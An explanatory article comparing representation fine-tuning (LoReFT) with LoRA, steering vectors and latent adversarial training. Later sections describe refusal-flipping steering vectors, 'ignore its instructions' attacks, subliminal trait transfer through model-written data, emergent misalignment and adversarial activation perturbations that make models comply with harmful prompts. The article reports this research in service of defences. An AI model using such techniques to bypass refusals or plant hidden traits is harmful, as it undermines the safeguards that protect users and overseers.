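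BREP trains on only the opening tokens of each solution, limits the size of the edit and stops editing after the first few tokens of the answer. Letting the edits continue through the whole answer lowered Llama-3 8B's score from 82.8% to 80.4%. Both explanations could be right, each for a different kind of edit, because RED edits the answer and LoReFT doesn't. Running LoReFT with edits on the answer's tokens as well would help to separate the two explanations.

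### How fair was the comparison?

*ReFT* took most of its baseline scores from earlier papers and ran new experiments only for its own methods. Copied scores can differ widely for nominally the same method. For LoRA on RoBERTa-base with the same number of parameters, the paper lists scores of 75.3 and 86.6 on one GLUE task, each from a different source. The source of the higher score reported medians instead of means, and its code used the test data to choose the best training epoch.

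*ReFT* criticises much of the literature for choosing settings by their test scores, which inflates results. For commonsense and arithmetic, it chose LoReFT's settings on 300 held-out GSM8K training problems. It also dropped three arithmetic tests because some of their questions had leaked into the shared training data. Any tuning of the baselines on test questions would have helped the baselines, so it can't explain LoReFT's lead on commonsense.

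The other two tests were less strict. For instruction following, the researchers chose settings by their scores on Alpaca-Eval itself, although with a different model, training set and judge version. For GLUE, they replaced some random seeds on tasks with unstable scores, and on one task with RoBERTa-large they kept the best of three runs for each seed.

LoReFT also trained for longer than DoRA, with six epochs (passes through the training data) on commonsense and 12 on arithmetic, compared with three for DoRA. With three epochs and the same number of updates, LoReFT on LLaMA-7B still led on commonsense, with 79.5%. On arithmetic it fell from 42.6% to 39.3%, so it trailed LoRA by 7.6 points instead of 4.3.

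More importantly, the copied LoRA scores may understate what LoRA can do. In their experiments, He and colleagues found that well-tuned LoRA matched most of its variants, and that the learning rate, the size of each training step, affected results more than any other setting. LoRA's 4.4-point deficit to DoRA on Llama-3 8B may therefore partly reflect poor settings.

*LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning, searching for the best learning rate each time. On small and medium-sized datasets for instruction following and reasoning, the two learned equally fast and reached the same loss, provided the LoRA rank was high enough for the amount of data. LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. LoRA also had to be applied to the MLP layers, since applying it only to the attention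 layers did worse even with the same number of parameters.

Thinking Machines' results weaken the case for LoReFT's parameter savings, although it did not test LoReFT. In reinforcement learning on maths problems, where the model learns from whether its answers are correct, rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning. On Llama-3.1 8B, rank-1 LoRA has about 3 million parameters, compared with about 2.1 million for rank-8 LoReFT in every layer. The LoRA baseline in *ReFT* had about 56 million. But in ordinary training on example answers, low-rank LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning once the dataset exceeded LoRA's capacity.

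### Fewer parameters, but how much less compute?

For a weight matrix with N rows and N columns, Thinking Machines counts N² multiplications for the forward pass, N² to pass the gradient back to the previous layer, and N² to compute the gradient for the weights themselves. Full fine-tuning needs all three. LoRA at rank r skips the last and adds a little work for its own two matrices:

full fine-tuning: 3N²

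LoRA: 2N² + 6Nr

With N = 4,096 and r = 32, full fine-tuning takes 50.3 million multiplications and LoRA takes 34.3 million. LoRA's matrices account for 0.8 million of its total, and the frozen weights account for the rest. LoReFT has to run the same frozen weights, so it does almost as much arithmetic as LoRA despite training 27 times fewer parameters.

Full fine-tuning can be faster than LoRA in practice. Ko (2025), in *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think*, timed both on an A100 GPU with batches of four 512-token texts. For GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, one forward and backward pass took 222 milliseconds with LoRA and 177 with full fine-tuning. Ko attributes this to the GPU handling LoRA's small extra matrices one after another, which wastes its capacity for parallel work. GPT-2 XL was the largest model timed, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

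The main benefit of training fewer parameters is lower memory use, and LoRA already gets nearly all of that benefit. The common optimiser Adam stores two numbers for each trained parameter, usually at four bytes each. For a 7B model, these numbers take up about 54 gigabytes with full fine-tuning, 0.45 gigabytes with the LoRA baseline and 0.017 gigabytes with LoReFT.

LoReFT's unmerged edits also slow generation slightly. In *ReFT*, rank-8 edits to the last prompt token in ten layers added about 0.05 seconds to the time LLaMA-7B took to generate 256 tokens.

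### LoRA first, then LoReFT

A developer can also combine LoRA with representation fine-tuning. *HEFT* (Hill, 2025) trained Llama-2 7B with rank-8 LoRA, merged the result into the weights, and then trained a rank-4 LoReFT edit after layer 15. The task was BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about a passage and has 3,270 test questions.

| Method | Epochs | Accuracy (%) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
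| LoReFT only | 20 | 83.36 | 2 h 19 min |
| LoRA only | 20 | 85.05 | 6 h 52 min |
| LoRA, then LoReFT | 3 + 3 | 85.17 | 1 h 23 min |
| LoRA, then LoReFT | 20 + 20 | 85.47 | 9 h 11 min |

Hill attributes the short run's result to the combination of methods, but its 0.12-point lead over LoRA alone amounts to only four questions. There is also no run with three epochs of LoRA alone, so LoRA might have done as well without the second stage.

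LoReFT trained hundreds of times fewer parameters than LoRA, but its epochs were only about three times as fast. Part of the speedup probably comes from the position of the edit, since gradients need to be computed only back to layer 15. Editing every layer would remove that advantage.

### Training across many devices

A low parameter count matters more in federated learning, where clients, such as phones or hospitals, train on their own data and send only their trained parameters to a server. The server combines the parameters and sends the result back, so training fewer parameters reduces network traffic.

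LoReFT's parameters are awkward to combine because different values can describe the same edit. For example, two clients' parameters can be equivalent but have opposite signs, so they average to zero. *FedReFT* (Siddika, Hossen and colleagues, 2025) replaces averaging with a method called All-But-Me. For each client, the server computes the geometric median of the other clients' parameters, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them. The client then moves its own parameters part of the way towards that point and makes the rows of R orthonormal again. This beat plain averaging by 0.6 to 1.9 points on three groups of tasks.

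Siddika and colleagues also compared FedReFT with federated versions of LoRA on five commonsense datasets, using Llama-3.2 3B. The averages here are calculated from the five listed scores because some of the paper's printed averages do not match them.

| Method | Trained parameters (millions) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FLoRA, a federated LoRA | 243.2 | 76.1 |
| FedReFT, rank 32 | 11.0 | 76.4 |
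| Fed-SB, a compact federated LoRA | 2.8 | 75.7 |
| FedReFT, rank 8 | 2.8 | 75.8 |

FedReFT needed far fewer parameters than FLoRA for the same accuracy, but had no real advantage over Fed-SB, another form of LoRA. It scored about ten points higher than both on HellaSwag but four to five points lower on WinoGrande, a test of working out which person or thing a sentence refers to. The LoRA scores again came from an earlier paper.

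### Tests by other groups

No independent group appears to have rerun the 2024 commonsense or Alpaca-Eval comparisons with newly tuned baselines. The closest evidence comes from papers that use LoReFT as a baseline or starting point for their own methods.

Siddika and colleagues got the opposite result from Liang and colleagues on GSM8K. Llama-3 8B scored 48.3% with non-federated LoReFT and 46.2% with LoRA, but Siddika and colleagues took the LoRA score from another paper.

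*You Only Pass Once* (2026) compared LoRA with a LoReFT-style edit on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a short-answer commonsense task in which the model picks the likelier explanation for a pair of observations. LoRA scored 78.5% and the edit scored 73.4%, although LoReFT had led on similar tasks in 2024. Both methods trained for three epochs on 15,000 examples, but LoRA had about three times as many parameters, and the result comes from a single run with the paper's own version of the edit.

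*Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that methods that edit activations often work with just 100 training examples. It describes ReFT as data-efficient but unreliable across tasks.

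## How much can a single trained vector do?

The steering vector is the smallest edit in the LoReFT family. It changes the hidden state h to h + αv, where v is a direction and α is a scaling factor. Adding one vector per layer to a frozen model can give most of the gain that full fine-tuning gives on school maths problems. A single vector at one layer can make a model bring a chosen subject into its answers, but it may also ruin the model's arithmetic.

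### Computed and trained vectors

Activation addition is the way to get v that takes the least compute. A researcher usually subtracts the average activation over a set of negative examples from the average over a set of positive ones, rather than comparing two single prompts. If two positive examples give (2, 1, 3) and (4, 1, 1), and two negative ones give (1, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 2), the averages are (3, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 2), so v = (2, −1, 0). The researcher then tries several values of α and keeps the best.

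How well a vector works depends heavily on the examples used to compute it. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) computed a refusal vector from each of seven datasets, using 128 refusals and 128 compliant answers each time. They then measured the share of test prompts on which the vector could switch the model's response from refusing to complying or the reverse. On Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, the share was 96% for the best dataset and 67% for the worst. This measure is generous because a prompt counted if any tested value of α switched the response, while a developer has to choose one value in advance.

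The other way is to train v by gradient descent with the model's weights frozen. Suppose the gradient at the edited representation is g = (−1, 2, 0), with v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and α = 5. The gradient for v is αg = (−5, 10, 0), and a step of size 0.01 changes v to (0.65, 0.7, 0). If α is also trainable, its gradient is the dot product of v and g, which is −0.6 + 1.6 = 1.0, so the same step lowers α to 4.99. When the edit covers many tokens, training adds up the gradients from all of them.

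### One vector per layer on maths problems

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, trained one vector per layer by reinforcement learning and added it at every token. The model writes 16 to 128 solutions to each problem. A solution scores 1 if it has the correct answer inside a marked box and 0 otherwise, and the training program then subtracts the problem's average score. If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, the correct ones get +0.75 and the others −0.25. The update makes solutions with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

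For Llama-3.1 8B, this takes 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers, or 131,072 parameters. Rank-8 LoReFT in every layer has 16 times as many parameters. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, for models trained on the same kind of problem.

| Task | Model | Untuned (%) | Vectors (%) | LoRA, rank 4 (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
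| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1 8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 44.5 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7 | 65.3 | 69.4 | 70.4 |
| MATH | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.8 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 27.4 |
| MATH | Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | 32.5 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.4 |

The researchers also trained on each dataset and tested on the other. Across all 16 comparisons, the vectors scored higher than full fine-tuning in five, tied in one and scored lower in ten, by at most 6.9 points. Their largest lead was 7.9 points, for Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on GSM8K and tested on MATH.

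Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the wins to the small number of parameters, which limits overfitting. But LoRA beat full fine-tuning by even more on the same model, so the full fine-tuning runs may have had poor settings. They acknowledge that they tried only a narrow range of settings.

Where the vectors trail, it is probably because, unlike LoRA, they apply the same shift to every token. On the three models with a GSM8K gap, LoRA reduced the gap from 5.1–6.6 points to 1.1–2.4 points.

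### Was the skill already there?

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning strengthens reasoning skills the model already has rather than creating new ones. Their argument relies on what they call a working assumption, that a steering vector can only amplify features already in the network. The experiment doesn't test this assumption. A vector added at an early layer changes the input to every later layer, and the accuracy figures don't rule out that those layers then do something new.

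The untuned scores also understate what the model can do, because a correct solution scores zero if the answer isn't boxed. Part of the rise from 0.6% to 73.8% must therefore come from learning the format.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, separated gains in formatting from gains in reasoning in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They found the directions that short reinforcement learning had strengthened most and added their sum to the untrained model at one layer. These directions mainly related to features such as step breaks and answer markers. Accuracy that required the right format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model, while accuracy that ignored format changed much less. Another 2,000 training steps raised that second measure from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training also improved reasoning.

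A trained vector can also improve a model's results by changing how its answers begin. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) trained a vector at a single layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At the last layer, the vector closed more than half of the gap to full fine-tuning. Its main effect was to make answers start with "To", and adding that word to the start of the untrained model's answers gave about three quarters of the vector's gain. The effect was weaker in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, where the favoured word was "Step".

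On harder problems an opening word does less. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by reinforcement learning on 120 problems from AIME, an American school maths competition:

- The untrained model solved 10.0% and the trained one 19.3%.
- Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Alright" raised its score to 13.2%.
- The untrained model reached 18.4% when it wrote the text itself but took the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed, at about 4% of positions.
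- Using the untrained model's own top choice at those positions gave only 14.7%.

The untrained model could therefore do most of the reasoning, but it would not have made the few choices that led to the right answer.

Whether better choices count as a new skill is partly a matter of definition. Du and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right after it. The model solved all 29 even before training when it had 64 attempts at each. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can still add new skills, because it improves the small steps a model can already do until the model can complete chains of them that it couldn't before. If a model gets each of five steps right half the time, it completes the chain in 3% of attempts, and at 90% per step it does so in 59%. With the same improvement per step, success on a 20-step chain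 would rise from about one in a million attempts to 12%, which for practical purposes is a new ability.

There is good evidence that short training on school maths mostly brings out what a small model can already do, but the evidence is much weaker for long training and hard problems. The success of steering vectors doesn't settle whether training brings out existing abilities or adds new ones.

### AxBench: steering towards a concept

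Developers often want to change the content or style of a model's replies, which don't have right answers as maths problems do. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this, built from 500 concepts for each of four model layers. The model has to follow an instruction while working in an unrelated concept, such as "references to the Golden Gate Bridge". A language model scores each reply 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. Scores of 2, 1 and 2 give 3 / (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero.

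Scores are averaged over layers of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. Prompting (asking for the concept in words) scored 0.894, rank-4 LoReFT 0.741, LoRA 0.615 and computed vectors 0.239. Vectors trained by gradient descent scored lowest, at 0.026.

Later work showed that the training recipe had caused the low scores. The benchmark's vectors were trained with α fixed at 1. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead drew a new α at random for each training step, from 2 to 20 on the Gemma-2 models, so that v works at a range of strengths. On layer 10 of the 2B model, this raised the score from 0.072 to 0.663.

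They also replaced the usual loss with a preference-based one, called RePS. Each training example has an instruction x, an ordinary reply y and a reply y_c that contains the concept. With the vector switched on, training compares the two replies:

Δ⁺ = β × (average log-probability per token of y_c) − (average log-probability per token of y)

The weight β is at least 1 and grows when y_c is unlikely under the unedited model. The loss is −log σ(Δ⁺), where the logistic function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. With β = 1 and averages of −2 for y_c and −1 for y, Δ⁺ is −1 and the loss is 1.31. If training changes the averages to −1 and −3, Δ⁺ is 2 and the loss falls to 0.13. A second term removes any positive component along v from the representation and trains the model to prefer the ordinary reply, so the same vector can add the concept or suppress it.

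### Training the factor along with the direction

Both recipes still need a search for the best α after training, separately for each vector. Bao and colleagues train α and v together. The difficulty is that the two multiply each other, so one training step changes the shift αv by three amounts:

change in αv = (Δα)v + α(Δv) + (Δα)(Δv)

Adam rescales gradients, so the size of each step depends mainly on the learning rate. The last term is therefore about as large as the product of the two learning rates. That product has to stay constant as the model's width d grows, or the shift will explode or vanish. Bao and colleagues scale the learning rate for α with √d and the rate for v with 1/√d, and they scale the starting values in the same way. With d = 4,096, √d is 64, so the entries of v start at around 1/64 and α starts at a small multiple of 64.

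The rule specifies how the rates should change with the width of the model, but not their actual values. Bao and colleagues still had to search for those, and the rates they chose for α ranged from 0.01 to 20. They estimate that their method needs up to 768 extra tuning runs at the start, and that the later savings make up for these runs after about 55 vectors.

They also apply the vector to only four prompt tokens, the first two and the last two. The table compares overall AxBench scores at one middle layer of each model.

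| Method | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| LoReFT, rank 4 | 0.701 | 0.777 | – |
| Computed vector | 0.297 | 0.322 | – |
| Trained vector, α fixed at 1 | 0.072 | 0.024 | – |
| Trained vector, random α | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
| Trained vector, joint training | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |
| The same, on four prompt tokens | 0.758 | 0.859 | 1.049 |
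| RePS, random α | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
| Preference loss, joint training, four prompt tokens | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

The best vectors beat prompting on the 2B and 32B models but not on the 9B model. Joint training adds little when the preference loss is used, and on the 9B model it made no real difference (0.886 against 0.892).

Editing more tokens can lower the overall score. In a smaller test, applying a vector to the whole prompt got the concept into the replies most reliably, but the model followed its instructions less well. The overall score on the 32B model was 0.88, compared with 1.16 for a vector on four tokens.

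A vector also beats rank-4 LoReFT here, although LoReFT can express every edit that a vector can. Bao and colleagues think LoReFT has more capacity than the task needs. On Gemma-2 2B, even a rank-1 ReFT edit could overfit the 72 training examples, steering the model on the training instructions but not on new ones. The gap was much wider in Wu, Yu and colleagues' tests on Gemma-3 27B, where a RePS vector scored 1.269, LoReFT 0.436 and prompting 1.547. They note that a longer search for settings might have helped LoReFT.

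### What steering costs

A vector that adds a concept to every reply can interfere with the model's other abilities. Bao and colleagues measured this by running steered models on a short version of GSM8K. They tested the jointly trained vectors that used the ordinary loss and averaged the scores over 50 concepts.

| Model | No steering (%) | Prompting (%) | Vector on every token (%) | Vector on four prompt tokens (%) |
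|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 79.0 | 61.0 | 10.7 | 50.5 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 93.0 | 88.6 | 8.6 | 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 97.0 | 93.4 | 6.6 | 78.2 |

A vector on every token almost destroys the model's arithmetic. Four edited tokens do far less damage, but still more than prompting.

Vectors are harder to override than prompts. Bao and colleagues tested this by having another model rewrite the test instructions to tell the steered model to leave the concept out. Prompting held up worst. The most robust method, a full-strength vector trained with the preference loss and applied to every token, was also one of the most damaging to arithmetic. Lowering α to 80% or 50% of full strength recovered accuracy but reduced robustness. Vectors applied to only four prompt tokens kept more accuracy for a given level of robustness, but on the two Gemma models they steered less well than vectors applied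 to every token when prompts were about 1,000 tokens long.

Wu, Yu and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which the developer wants to keep something out of the replies and the user asks for it anyway. They trained a vector for each of 20 rules and applied it with a negative α. When users told Gemma-3 27B to ignore its instructions, it scored 0.734 with the vectors and 0.275 with a written rule placed before the user's message. Written rules did worse on larger models, which are better at following instructions, including the instruction to ignore the rule. Without an attack, written instructions suppressed concepts better than the vectors did.

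### Subliminal learning

Fine-tuning can also install a steering vector unintentionally. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's outputs even though the outputs are unrelated to it. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, gave a teacher a standing instruction such as "You love cats" and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 examples with rank-8 LoRA. When asked for its favourite animal, the student tended to choose cats.

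Their explanation is that the instruction acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and the student learns a similar vector. They computed the teacher's vector as its average activation with the instruction minus its average with a neutral one. The student's vector is the average change that fine-tuning made to its activations. During training, the two became increasingly aligned, while students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher showed almost no alignment. Four interventions then tested whether the vectors cause the effect:

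- Removing the teacher's vector while it wrote the numbers almost eliminated the trait in the student.
- Steering the teacher with the vector, without the instruction, passed the trait on.
- Adding the student's vector to the untrained model produced the trait.
- Resetting the student's component along its vector to the untrained model's value removed over half of the trait.

A vector for cats also slightly changes the probabilities of number tokens, in ways specific to that model. A student trained on those numbers can predict them better by learning the same shift, which also gives it the preference for cats. This would explain why the trait rarely passes between different models. The explanation also helps predict which traits will transfer. Of 16 animals, steering could not make Qwen2.5-7B favour four (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), and preferences for those four did not pass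 to the student either. Students even learned random vectors, which had no visible meaning.

The finding covers a narrow kind of fine-tuning. The teacher's trait came from something close to a constant shift, so there was a constant shift to learn. Correct answers to maths problems or examples of good translations don't come from such a shift. The trait also transferred only with low-rank training and an adaptive optimiser such as Adam. Full fine-tuning did not transfer it in any of the three models tested, and plain gradient descent did not transfer it even when it reached a similarly low loss. Blank and colleagues do not claim that the vector explains the whole effect, and their results were less clear when they trained Qwen for ten epochs instead of two.

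For developers who use LoRA, checking the content of training data is not enough when another copy of the same model wrote it. Openly bad data on a narrow subject is also a risk, because fine-tuning on it can make a model behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) extracts steering vectors from narrowly fine-tuned models by averaging the change in their activations, and finds that adding these vectors to a model can also produce the broad misbehaviour.

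## How does latent adversarial training work?

Latent adversarial training (LAT) also adds vectors to a model's hidden representations, but to make the model fail. For each harmful prompt, the training program searches for a limited change to the activations that makes the model comply. It then updates the weights so that the model refuses even with that change in place. The added vectors are used only during training, and the finished model keeps the new weights.

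### The objective

Sheshadri and colleagues describe LAT by cutting the model in two at a chosen layer. The first part, f, turns a prompt x into activations, one vector per token. The second part, g, turns the activations into probabilities for the answer. The model normally computes g(f(x)), and during LAT it computes

g(f(x) + δ)

where the perturbation δ has one vector for each perturbed token. If y is the answer the developer wants and L is the loss, the outer objective is

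minimise over θ the sum over all examples of L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

Here θ covers the weights of both f and g. The "adversary" is the part of the training program that picks δ, and it comes in two versions. An untargeted adversary makes the good answer as unlikely as it can:

maximise over δ the loss L(g(f(x) + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A targeted adversary makes one particular bad answer, ỹ, as likely as it can:

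minimise over δ the loss L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The length of δ, written ‖δ‖, is its L2 norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and ε is the perturbation bound.

Untargeted and targeted adversaries can choose different perturbations. Suppose that perturbation A gives a refusal a probability of 0.1, a harmful answer 0.1 and nonsense 0.8, while perturbation B gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. An untargeted adversary maximizes the loss on the refusal, which is −log 0.1 = 2.30 with A and 1.61 with B, so it chooses A. A targeted adversary minimizes the loss on the harmful answer, which is 2.30 with A and 0.36 with B, so it chooses B. Training against A teaches the model to avoid nonsense, which is less useful against jailbreaks than learning to resist B.

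Untargeted LAT needs no examples of the failure. For that reason, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used it in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* to try to protect models against problems that a developer has not found yet, such as a hidden trigger planted in the training data.

Targeted LAT needs a bad answer for each prompt, but the answer can show any behaviour the developer wants to prevent. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), the bad answer agrees with an undesirable statement about personality. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), it leaks private information.

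For jailbreaks, Sheshadri and colleagues combine both aims in one attack loss. If r is the harmful answer and c the refusal, the adversary minimises

attack loss = −log P(r) − log(1 − P(c))

with both probabilities computed under the perturbation. In the example, this is 2.41 for A and 0.58 for B, so the adversary still picks B.

### Finding the perturbation

Each training step starts with a batch of harmful prompts and a choice of layers. In their jailbreak experiments on Llama-2 7B, Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed the residual stream at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. The perturbation at layer 8 affects all later layers, so the activations at layer 16 have already changed when the program perturbs them. The program optimises all four perturbations together but bounds each one separately.

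The adversary perturbs the hidden states of only the prompt's tokens. The adversary's loss and the model's loss each cover both the harmful answer and the refusal, which contain different tokens, so a perturbation fitted to the tokens of the harmful answer would not properly apply to the refusal. Perturbing the prompt still affects the whole answer, as LoReFT's edits do, because later tokens attend to the prompt.

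The search for δ uses projected gradient descent (PGD). With the weights fixed, the program runs the model with the current δ, computes the attack loss and its gradient with respect to δ, and moves δ a small step in the direction that helps the attack. If δ is then longer than the bound, the projection step scales it back to the bound without changing its direction.

Here is an example with two entries, a bound of 1 and a step size of 0.8. Each gradient points in the direction that makes the harmful answer more likely, and the program scales it to length 1 before using it.

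1. δ starts at (0, 0).
2. The first gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. Scaling gives (0.6, 0.8), and a step of 0.8 gives δ = (0.48, 0.64). Its length is 0.8, so it needs no projection.
3. The next gradient is (1, 0). The step gives (1.28, 0.64), which has length 1.43.
4. Dividing by 1.43 brings the length back to 1, so δ is now about (0.89, 0.45).

The second gradient differs from the first because the model's response changes as δ moves. After projection, δ's second entry has fallen from 0.64 to 0.45, even though the second gradient step did not reduce it. Once δ has reached the bound, more movement in one direction leaves less room for the others.

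Xhonneux and colleagues instead take a step using only the sign of each entry of the gradient. With the gradient (3, 4), the signs are (1, 1), so the same step size gives (0.8, 0.8), which projection shortens to (0.71, 0.71).

Casper and colleagues add a second limit. They clip every entry of the perturbed activations to the range between the smallest and largest entries in the batch's unperturbed activations. If the range is −5 to 9, an entry of 9.4 becomes 9. This reduces the risk that the adversary succeeds by pushing activations to values the model would never produce.

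### Updating the model

The program now holds δ fixed and updates the weights. Sheshadri and colleagues use the attack loss with the two answers swapped:

defence loss = −log P(c) − log(1 − P(r))

With perturbation B, the refusal has probability 0.2 and the harmful answer 0.7, so the defence loss is 1.61 + 1.20 = 2.81. If an update raises the refusal to 0.6 and lowers the harmful answer to 0.3, the loss falls to 0.87. (Real answers have many tokens, and these figures treat each answer as one.)

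The "away" term in this loss, −log(1 − P(r)), has another common form, log P(r), which keeps falling as P(r) approaches zero. A drop in P(r) from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers log P(r) by 4.6 but −log(1 − P(r)) by only 0.01. Training with log P(r) can therefore concentrate on answers that the model already almost never gives, so Xhonneux and colleagues use it with a cut-off. They also tried −log(1 − P(r)) and could not find a model that was both robust and reasonably useful, although the same term worked for Sheshadri and colleagues. The two groups' methods differ in several other ways, so this does not show which form is better in general.

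A third loss protects the model's ordinary abilities. The program runs the model on harmless prompts with no perturbation and adds one of two penalties:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** makes the answers in a dataset of ordinary conversations more likely.
- **A KL penalty** measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of the original model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence.

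For two possible next tokens, with original probabilities p₁ and p₂ and new probabilities q₁ and q₂, the KL penalty is

p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂)

If the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the new model gives both 0.5, the KL penalty is 0.236 − 0.153 ≈ 0.08. It is zero when the probabilities haven't changed. If the dataset's answer uses the second token, supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards it, even if the original model's preference for the first was sensible. The KL penalty instead pulls the model back towards 0.7 and 0.3.

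Sheshadri and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning for Llama-2 and the KL penalty for Llama-3, and found that the KL penalty generally worked better. They suggest that it helps most when the model is already better than the dataset. They also report that training was hard to keep stable without ordinary data.

### Settings

In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) trained their own LAT models to compare with another defence. The table shows their choices alongside those in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*.

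| Setting | Assogba and colleagues | *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* |
|---|---|---|
| Where the adversary acts | Token embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24 | Four layers, at about 20%, 45%, 70% and 90% of the model's depth |
| Bound | 6 | 2 |
| PGD steps per attack | 16 | 8 |
| PGD learning rate | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Model updates per attack | 4 | 2 |
| Training steps | 500 | 60 |

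Assogba and colleagues train only a rank-64 LoRA on the attention and MLP matrices, which has 524,288 parameters for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. Each PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass, and so does each model update. A 16-step attack and the four updates that use it therefore take 20 forward and 20 backward passes, not counting ordinary data, compared with four of each for plain refusal training. Reusing the attack saves compute, but the last three updates train against a perturbation fitted to slightly older weights.

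An attack's strength depends on more than the size of the bound, partly because the bound can apply to each token or to the whole prompt. Xhonneux and colleagues apply theirs to each token, while Assogba and colleagues write only ‖δ‖ < 6, which could mean either. If the limit is 6 for each of 50 tokens, the perturbation of the whole prompt can reach a norm of 6 × √50 ≈ 42.

The step size can also limit the perturbation. If each PGD step changed every entry by 0.001, as a sign step would, 16 steps could move a 4,096-entry vector by at most 16 × 0.001 × √4,096 ≈ 1.02. A bound of 6 per token would then have no effect, and the number of steps would limit the distance instead. With other update rules, the distance depends on the size of the gradients.

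There is no principled way to choose which layers to attack or the bound on the attack's size. Casper and colleagues tried many single layers and settled on layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2 7B. Sheshadri and colleagues got better results by attacking several layers, and settled on four, spaced about evenly. They searched for a suitable bound in every experiment. When they trained a model to forget dangerous knowledge, attacking an earlier layer required a smaller bound, because otherwise the adversary stopped the model from forgetting anything. Casper and colleagues found latent adversarial training less predictable and harder to set up than training against attacks on the input.

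Activations vary much more along some directions than others, which is part of the difficulty in bounding perturbations. Suppose their standard deviation is 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another. A perturbation of length 1 is then a tenth of a standard deviation along the first direction, which may hardly affect the model, and ten standard deviations along the second. Whitening divides each component of the perturbation by the standard deviation along its direction, and the bound applies to the rescaled vector. Casper and colleagues tried a normalised bound of this kind and found no clear difference. When Sheshadri and colleagues used whitening to make a model forget the Harry Potter books, the model forgot less than one trained without whitening but kept more of its general ability. They also trained only a rank-64 LoRA in that run, so the whitening may not be the cause.

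### How much freedom the adversary has

For a prompt of 50 tokens and a model with 4,096 numbers per token, an adversary at four layers controls

50 × 4,096 × 4 = 819,200 numbers

In latent adversarial training, the adversary finds a new perturbation for each prompt. By comparison, the LoReFT edits for LLaMA-7B have 2,097,408 parameters in total, and the same parameters are used for every prompt.

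At any single token and layer, the adversary's change is a steering vector. A developer's steering vector has to represent something that many prompts have in common, but an adversary with 200 separate vectors per prompt can use features specific to that prompt.

The adversary's choice of direction matters more than the length of its perturbation. A random vector of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions typically has a component of only about 1/64 along any given direction. If refusal depends mainly on one direction, random noise barely affects it, while the adversary can put its whole perturbation along that direction. Casper and colleagues used random perturbations of the same size as a control, and LAT at the best layer usually gave a better balance of robustness and ordinary performance than these did. The adversary may not need so many numbers, and later work has tried to replace them with a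 single direction.

### Attacking the embeddings

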